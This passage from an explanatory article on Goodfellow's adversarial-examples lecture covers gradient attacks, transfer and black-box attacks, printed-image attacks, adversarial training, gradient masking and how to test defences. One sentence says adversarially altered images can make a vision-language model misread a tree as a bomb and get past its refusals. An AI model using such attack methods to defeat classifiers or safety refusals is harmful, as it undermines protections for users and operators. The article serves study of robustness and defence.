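On the three-input model, PGD does no better than FGSM, because the signs of the gradient never change and the steps end at the same point. PGD helps when the gradient changes direction along the way. Kurakin and colleagues used an early version of PGD that they called the basic iterative method. They moved each pixel one brightness level at a time, with 5 steps for ε = 4 and 20 for ε = 16. They also tried a targeted version, which pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With ε = 8, the targeted version cut accuracy to zero on 102 random images, while FGSM left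 it at 30.4% on a different random set.

The lecture's main method is FGSM, though Johnnyasd12's notes show that Goodfellow also mentioned a multi-step attack by Nicholas Carlini, built on the optimiser Adam. By March 2018 Mądry and colleagues were telling MIT students that FGSM was "heavily discouraged" for both attack and defence, because it relies on the gradient at one point to predict the model's behaviour all around it. But slides from a University of Washington course describe one gradient step as "sufficient" in practice. One step is often enough to show that an undefended network is vulnerable, but it is a poor measure of robustness.

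PGD can also miss the worst perturbation, since it may stop at a local peak in the loss. The MIT notes describe experiments that checked for this by starting PGD from many random points around each image and continuing until the loss levelled off. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This makes a much higher peak less likely, but every run could still have missed one.

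### Attacking a model through a substitute

When the target model's weights are hidden, Goodfellow's solution in the lecture is to make adversarial examples for a substitute model and rely on them transferring to the target. According to Chadha's notes, *What are adversarial examples?*, the attacker chooses inputs and trains the substitute on the target's outputs for them. The attack works even if the target has no usable gradient.

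*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured transfer between five kinds of model trained on MNIST. Decision trees were the easiest to fool with examples made for other kinds of model, misclassifying 47.20% to 89.29% of them. Deep networks were the hardest, misclassifying 0.82% to 38.27%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the attack on decision trees made much smaller changes than the other attacks did, so its examples were less likely to fool other models.

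Transfer was usually stronger between models of the same kind. Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Logistic regression models misclassified over 94% of the examples made for one another, and deep networks at least 49%. Denk's (2018) summary of the lecture puts transfer between models trained on different data at about 70%, which is at best a rough average given this spread.

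Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They used 800 queries to train a logistic regression substitute, and the resulting examples caused error rates of 96.19% at Amazon and 88.94% at Google. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that Papernot and colleagues had supplied the hosted classifiers' training data themselves.

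Liu and colleagues worked with five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When they attacked one network, the others still classified between 5% and 39% of the altered images correctly. They then attacked four networks together by optimising the image against the average of their output probabilities. The network they left out classified at most 6% of the images correctly. Viewers' notes on the lecture record a success rate of almost 100% for this method.

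That rate applies only to untargeted attacks. When Liu and colleagues attacked a single network to get a chosen wrong label, another network gave the same label at most 4% of the time. Attacking four networks raised this to between 11% and 46%, depending on which network they left out. They submitted their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they knew nothing about. By their own judgement, 76% of the images made with several networks got labels unrelated to the true one, and 18% got labels close to the intended one.

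Later attacks made transfer more reliable. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average success rate above 98.6% for images made against four networks. The averages in its results table include those four networks, so they overstate success against unfamiliar ones. An earlier method in the table averages 94.8% overall, but between 86.6% and 91.3% on each of the three networks left out of the attack. All these tests used convolutional networks from the mid-2010s, so the figures may not hold for the much larger vision models of 2026. Newer models are also targets. Jia's slides include a picture of a tree altered so that a vision-language model interprets it as a bomb. Attackers can use such images to get past the model's refusals.

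### Why transfer works, and what "25 dimensions" means

Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar weights, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights also aligns with another's. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another, which counts against this explanation. Their finding doesn't rule out some shared direction, because two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine that looks like zero in a table could still be well above chance.

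Liu and colleagues did find that the networks' decision boundaries lay close together. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the gap on MNIST. Along the attack direction, one network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in L2 norm, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of length 5 goes well past both, so it can transfer even if a different direction would work better against the second network.

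The lecture's estimate of about 25 adversarial directions comes from the same paper, although the MIT notes give approximately 50. Tramèr and colleagues searched for mutually perpendicular perturbations, each with an L2 norm of at most 5, that could each fool a network alone. If each must have at least a fraction α of the effect of an equally large perturbation along the gradient, at most 1/α² of them can exist, because the squared components of a unit vector along perpendicular directions add up to no more than 1. The limit is 25 directions for α = 0.2 and 100 for α = 0.1.

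| Pair of MNIST networks | Directions that fool the attacked network | Directions that also fool the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

These are averages over many images. The lecture's 25 is the number of directions that fool both fully connected networks, and the MIT notes' 50 is probably rounded up from the 44.28 for the attacked network alone. Neither number applies to adversarial examples in general, because convolutional networks have far lower counts and a larger size limit would allow more directions. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) treats the directions as an indicator of the adversarial region's size, not as a full description of the region.

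Random perturbations of length 5 that mixed these directions also fooled the attacked fully connected network 99% of the time and the other one 89%. But vulnerable models don't always share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which attacks failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so a defence against transfer may be possible even for models that are vulnerable to direct attack.

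### Printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the attacks still work on printed images. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting, cropped the pictures automatically and gave them to Inception v3. They did not adapt the perturbations to the camera. The table shows the share of images classified correctly with ε = 16, using 102 random images for each attack.

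| Attack | Altered images, original files | Altered images, photographed | Clean images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

FGSM was the weakest attack on the original files but the strongest after printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks rely on subtler combinations of pixel values, which printing and photography destroy. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression also undid many of the iterative attacks, while changing the brightness or contrast had little effect.

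An attacker can also choose which images to print. When Kurakin and colleagues used only images on which the attack had already succeeded with high confidence, accuracy on the FGSM photographs fell to 5.1%. The same selection made the least-likely-class attack less effective, raising accuracy to 87.5%. The team also fooled a phone app that ran a different model, though only as a demonstration.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed Kurakin's procedure with an iPhone 13 Pro and limits of 2 to 16 brightness levels, but got a different result. Printing destroyed the ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the model classified the photographs correctly. When the researchers computed the loss from the model's predictions on printed and photographed images, the attacks worked again, often reducing accuracy to zero. Whether unadapted perturbations survive therefore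 seems to depend on the equipment and the model. The MIT notes also mention 3D-printed objects that classifiers get wrong from many angles and under different lighting.

### Are people vulnerable too?

Viewers' notes seem to disagree about whether Goodfellow said adversarial examples work on the human brain. Johnnyasd12 recorded that even attacks made against several models don't, while Chadha wrote that adversarial examples work on the brain too. The notes can both be right, because the slide shows an optical illusion in which concentric circles look like intertwined spirals. Such illusions fool people, but nobody makes them by following a classifier's gradient. Goodfellow had already listed the belief that human brains make similar mistakes as a misconception in an earlier article.

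Nine months after the lecture, Goodfellow co-authored a study that qualified this view, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made targeted images against ten networks at once, adding to each network a layer that blurs the image as the human eye does. They showed 38 people each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The limit on the perturbation was ε = 32, large enough for people to notice the change.

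People made more mistakes on the altered images than on clean ones. To check that the perturbation hadn't simply made the images harder to see, the researchers turned it upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation had less effect, clearly for pets and vegetables but only marginally for spiders and snakes. In another test, both of the answers people could choose were wrong. They might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. People chose the attack's target class significantly more often than chance.

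With unlimited time, people generally weren't fooled, so Goodfellow's remark still holds for anyone who has time to look properly. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain's feedback connections, which have little time to act in a brief glimpse, may make people more robust. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that can't be made using networks without such connections.

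## How to train against adversarial examples and test the result

On one slide, Goodfellow lists twelve defences that failed. Some are ordinary remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay, dropout and averaging several networks. Others are meant to repair or re-examine the image at test time, such as passing it through an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input) or looking at several parts of it separately.

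The slide gives no figures, but Goodfellow and colleagues had tested some of these defences in 2014. They added two kinds of random noise to MNIST training images, with ε = 0.25. The resulting networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random noise hardly moves an image along the gradient, so it rarely makes a training image harder to classify. With weight decay at a strength of 0.0025, a network could not get below 5% error on its training set, and weaker weight decay had no benefit.

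Adversarial examples can also fool generative models, which looked more promising because a model that learns what real images look like might detect a strange one. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a generative model and raised its error rate on digits from 0.88% to 97.5%. In the Berkeley version of the talk, Goodfellow explains that two generative models can fit the data about equally well and still disagree about classes. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and one model gives an unusual image a density of 0.003 as a cat and 0.001 as a dog, while another gives it the reverse. Both give the image an overall density of 0.002, so training that uses only overall density can't choose between them, even though the first model gives "cat" a 75% probability and the second gives "dog" 75%. Classification depends on the probability of each class given the image, and johnnyasd12 noted that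 only a carefully designed generative model might get this right.

### The training loop

Goodfellow's remedy relies on the universal approximator theorem, which says that a network with one hidden layer can represent essentially any function if the layer is large enough. That includes a function that stays constant around each training image and changes only between classes. Ordinary training doesn't lead the network to this function, so adversarial training changes the loss:

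1. Take a batch of training images x with their correct labels y.
2. Hold the weights θ fixed and make an adversarial version of each image with FGSM.
3. Compute the loss on the clean and altered images, using the original labels for both.
4. Change the weights to lower a mixture of the two losses, and repeat with the next batch.

The mixed loss is

J̃ = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ), y).

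Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5, their first guess, in every experiment. For the three-input model attacked earlier, the clean loss was 0.51 and the loss under attack was 0.80, so the mixed loss is about 0.66. The loop makes new adversarial examples for every batch, so they always target the current weights. But step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, so it doesn't account for how the attacker would respond to the new weights.

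On MNIST, this training cut the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84% for a maxout network with 240 units per layer, a difference of ten images in the 10,000-image test set. Enlarging the network to 1,600 units per layer raised the clean error to 1.14% without adversarial training, but with it the error averaged 0.782% over five runs.

The paper's best-known result, a fall in error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, comes after this enlargement, so those two figures and the earlier 0.94% and 0.84% do not all describe one network before and after training. When fooled, the trained network still gave its wrong answers with high confidence, averaging 81.4%.

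### Why neural networks gain more than other models

Goodfellow claims that adversarial training can make neural networks more secure than other kinds of model. A linear model can't keep its output constant around each training image and still give different answers to different images, so it benefits much less from adversarial training.

Logistic regression makes the limit easy to see. Let y be +1 or −1, and let the score be w·x + b. The best attack lowers the correct class's margin, y(w·x + b), by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

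log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

(The 2014 paper also puts y in front of the ε term, which gives the wrong sign when y = −1.) The term ε‖w‖₁ penalises large weights, much as weight decay does, but it stops mattering for images the model classifies with a wide margin. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even then.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers have a different problem, which Goodfellow calls overfitting on his slide. They store the altered images without learning a general rule, so an attacker can look for directions the stored images don't cover.

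A later slide is titled "Weaknesses Persist". Three months before the lecture, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, had explained the main weakness. A network trained on one-step attacks usually resists new one-step attacks, but slower iterative attacks usually fool it.

### When the gradient misleads the attacker

Goodfellow and Papernot also suspected that part of the apparent success was gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without fixing the classifier's errors. Their example is a classifier that outputs only "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to alter the image. But the classifier still mislabels every image it mislabelled before, and the attacker can find those images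 through a substitute model.

The 2014 experiment already showed a possible sign of masking. Examples made for the undefended network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made directly against the trained network fooled it 17.9% of the time, even though an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, including Goodfellow, traced the cause in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which they first released in the month of the lecture and later revised. During one-step training, a network can lower its loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface sharply around each training image, which sends the one-step attack in a poor direction. The researchers tested an Inception v3 network trained on one-step attacks on ImageNet, with ε = 16/256.

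| Attack on 10,000 images | Error, ordinary network | Error, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One step, as used in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Both networks had an error of 22.0% on clean images, so the trained one looks almost immune in the first row. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient removed most of that protection. On the trained network, this worked better than taking two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was a less useful direction for the first step than a random one. The trained network's gradients were also larger on average than the ordinary network's, although Goodfellow and Papernot had thought that masking flattened the model.

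Tramèr and colleagues' own remedy was to train partly on adversarial examples made against other, fixed networks, because the network being trained can't weaken those attacks. This cut the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but raised the error on clean examples by about two percentage points. It didn't protect against iterative attacks by someone who has the network's weights.

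### Training against a stronger attack

In June 2017, Mądry's group at MIT published the approach that most later work builds on. They treated training as a contest between an attacker who chooses the perturbation η and a defender who chooses the weights θ:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of J(θ, x + η, y) over all η with max norm at most ε ].

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then lowers the loss on the images PGD finds. This stronger attack is harder for a model to defeat by distorting its loss surface, but it takes much more computation. If each attack takes seven steps, every weight update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

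Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked this defence and could not refute the claims made for it. The defence was 47% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Their ordinary network was 95% accurate on clean images but has almost no resistance to attacks of that size.

The same method did much better on MNIST, but MNIST is an unusually easy case. With ε = 0.25, the attack can't push a blank or fully inked pixel past 0.5, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 removes most of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that this rounding gave similar robustness without adversarial training. Goodfellow told researchers to "Please quit caring about MNIST" in his December 2017 workshop slides, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*.

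### How to test a defence

Those slides also presented thermometer encoding, a defence that Goodfellow and three co-authors had built on the linearity explanation. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and the network no longer responds in proportion to the pixel's value. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding seemed to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 80%.

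Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30%, well below the 47% for PGD training without the encoding. The encoding had no useful gradient, so they used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients, but still ran the real encoding to get the network's output. The same method works on any defence that processes the image without changing it much, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the compression, then computes the gradient as if the compression had left the image unchanged. Against defences that use random numbers, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws.

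Researchers at a major 2018 conference claimed that nine defences could withstand attackers with full access. Athalye and colleagues found that seven depended on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. They also list five warning signs that a defence masks gradients.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones | The iterative attack has probably got stuck |
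| Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones | An attacker with the weights can also use any black-box attack |
| Some images survive an attack with no size limit | The attacker could replace the whole image |
| Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss | The gradient should guide the search better than chance |
| A much larger ε doesn't help the attacker | Every change allowed before is still allowed |

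Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Its accuracy was 67% on examples transferred from another network but 80% under the direct attack, which was supposed to be stronger. Goodfellow had mentioned in his slides that it brought only a small improvement against transferred examples. Testing for the last sign requires an iterative attack, because FGSM also stops improving with larger ε on some undefended ImageNet networks.

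Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, even though it misses some masking in defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

More generally, they advise stating exactly what the attacker knows and may change, then designing a new attack for the finished defence. A tester should also count an image as safe only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If one attack makes the model misclassify half the images and a second does the same for the other half, each leaves accuracy at 50%, but an attacker who tries both reduces it to zero.

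### How Goodfellow's advice changed

A year after the Stanford lecture, Goodfellow gave a keynote at a security workshop and published it as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He now called attacks within a fixed ε a "toy game", useful for basic research but irrelevant to most real security problems. A real attacker can put stickers on a road sign or choose an unusual photograph, and has no reason to limit how much each pixel changes.

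Goodfellow had hoped that a simple idea would solve the toy game and also work outside it. Instead, the best defences came from training directly on the attack used in the test, and they failed when the attacker switched to a different measure of the size of the change to the input. Defences with mathematical proofs had the same limitation, since each proof covered only one measure. He recommended studying other kinds of attack and looking for indirect methods, such as label smoothing, which trains a network to give slightly less certain answers.

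Goodfellow also stressed that the outcome depends on who moves first. The defender usually wins when the attacker moves first, because the defender can train on the attacks. When the defender moves first, the attacker can study the defence and adapt, which Goodfellow considered the main reason the problem remained unsolved.

In 2014 adversarial training improved accuracy on clean digits, but by 2018 the strongest defences usually lowered clean accuracy. Goodfellow suggested choosing a model based on the share of inputs likely to be attacks. He considered adversarial logit pairing the best defence for ImageNet, but it was worth using only if attacks made up more than about 7.1% of inputs. He warned that a better attack could change the calculation, and within weeks other researchers reduced that defence's accuracy almost to zero.

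### Robust accuracy since then

Networks have slowly improved at the toy game. By the end of 2024, the best published CIFAR-10 networks had a robust accuracy of about 74% at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The best ImageNet networks had about 60% at ε = 4/255. Current records may be higher.

The robust CIFAR-10 networks were about 94% accurate on clean images, while the best ordinary networks exceed 99%. Goodfellow calculates that the robust network is the better choice once attacks make up about 6% of inputs, if the ordinary network fails on every attacked image. On ImageNet the drop in clean accuracy is larger, from more than 90% to about 79%.

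These scores are at least easy to compare, because a program can check the size of the perturbation and the label. Language models are harder to test, because there is no agreed limit on how an attacker may change a prompt, and people often have to judge whether an answer counts as a failure.

### Learning from unlabelled data

The last part of the lecture covers uses that involve no attacker. Adversarial training needs correct labels, which most data lacks, so virtual adversarial training uses the model's own prediction instead. If the model classifies an unlabelled picture as probably a bird and maybe a plane, the method finds the small perturbation that changes this prediction the most, then trains the model to give its original prediction for the altered picture.

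The added loss is the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities before and after the perturbation, which measures how much they differ. With no perturbation, the loss is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and gives no direction. The method therefore starts from a tiny random perturbation and computes the gradient there. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) report in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that this takes at most two forward and backward passes through the network.

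Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) adapted the method to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so they perturbed the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. An attacker couldn't make such a change by typing, and the paper presents the method as a way to improve accuracy, not as a defence.

The lecture shows their results for RCV1, a collection of Reuters news articles in 55 topics. The network learned from 15,564 labelled and 668,640 unlabelled articles.

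| Training method | Test error on RCV1 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.40% |
| Adversarial | 7.12% |
| Virtual adversarial | 7.05% |
| Both | 6.97% |
| Both, with a network that reads in both directions | 6.68% |

The best earlier result was 7.15%. Goodfellow's chart starts at 6%, which makes the gains look larger than they are. The last row also uses a different network, with no baseline for comparison, so only the fall from 7.40% to 6.97% clearly comes from the training.

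On IMDB film reviews, virtual adversarial training cut the error from 7.39% to 5.91%, while random perturbations of the same data cut it only to 6.78%. It also separated words that are grammatically similar but opposite in meaning, so that "bad" fell from the third-closest word to "good" to the twenty-first. On Rotten Tomatoes, which had fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets and nearly eight million unlabelled reviews, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. The researchers suspect that the unlabelled reviews outweighed the labelled ones, so training favoured consistent predictions over correct ones.

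### Designs that fool the model

Goodfellow ends with model-based optimisation, in which a computer searches for the design that gets the best predicted score. In his example, a network learns to predict a car's speed from its blueprint, and the computer then adjusts the blueprint to raise the prediction. He hoped the same approach could produce new drugs and faster chips.

The search works like an attack on a classifier. Suppose the blueprint is a list of 10,000 numbers, and the network responds linearly with an average weight of 0.4 km/h per unit. Changing every number by 0.01 in the right direction raises the predicted speed by 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40 km/h, even though changes that small may not affect the real car at all.

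Researchers who design proteins and other objects from fixed records of past experiments have run into this problem. A 2021 method, conservative objective models, handles it much like adversarial training does. It searches for designs that the predictor scores highly and trains the predictor to lower those scores, while keeping its predictions accurate for designs in the records. This makes the predictor's scores more conservative, but it can also lower the score of a design that is actually better. The trainer knows the right label for a slightly altered photograph of a cat, but can't know the true speed of a new car until someone builds or simulates it.
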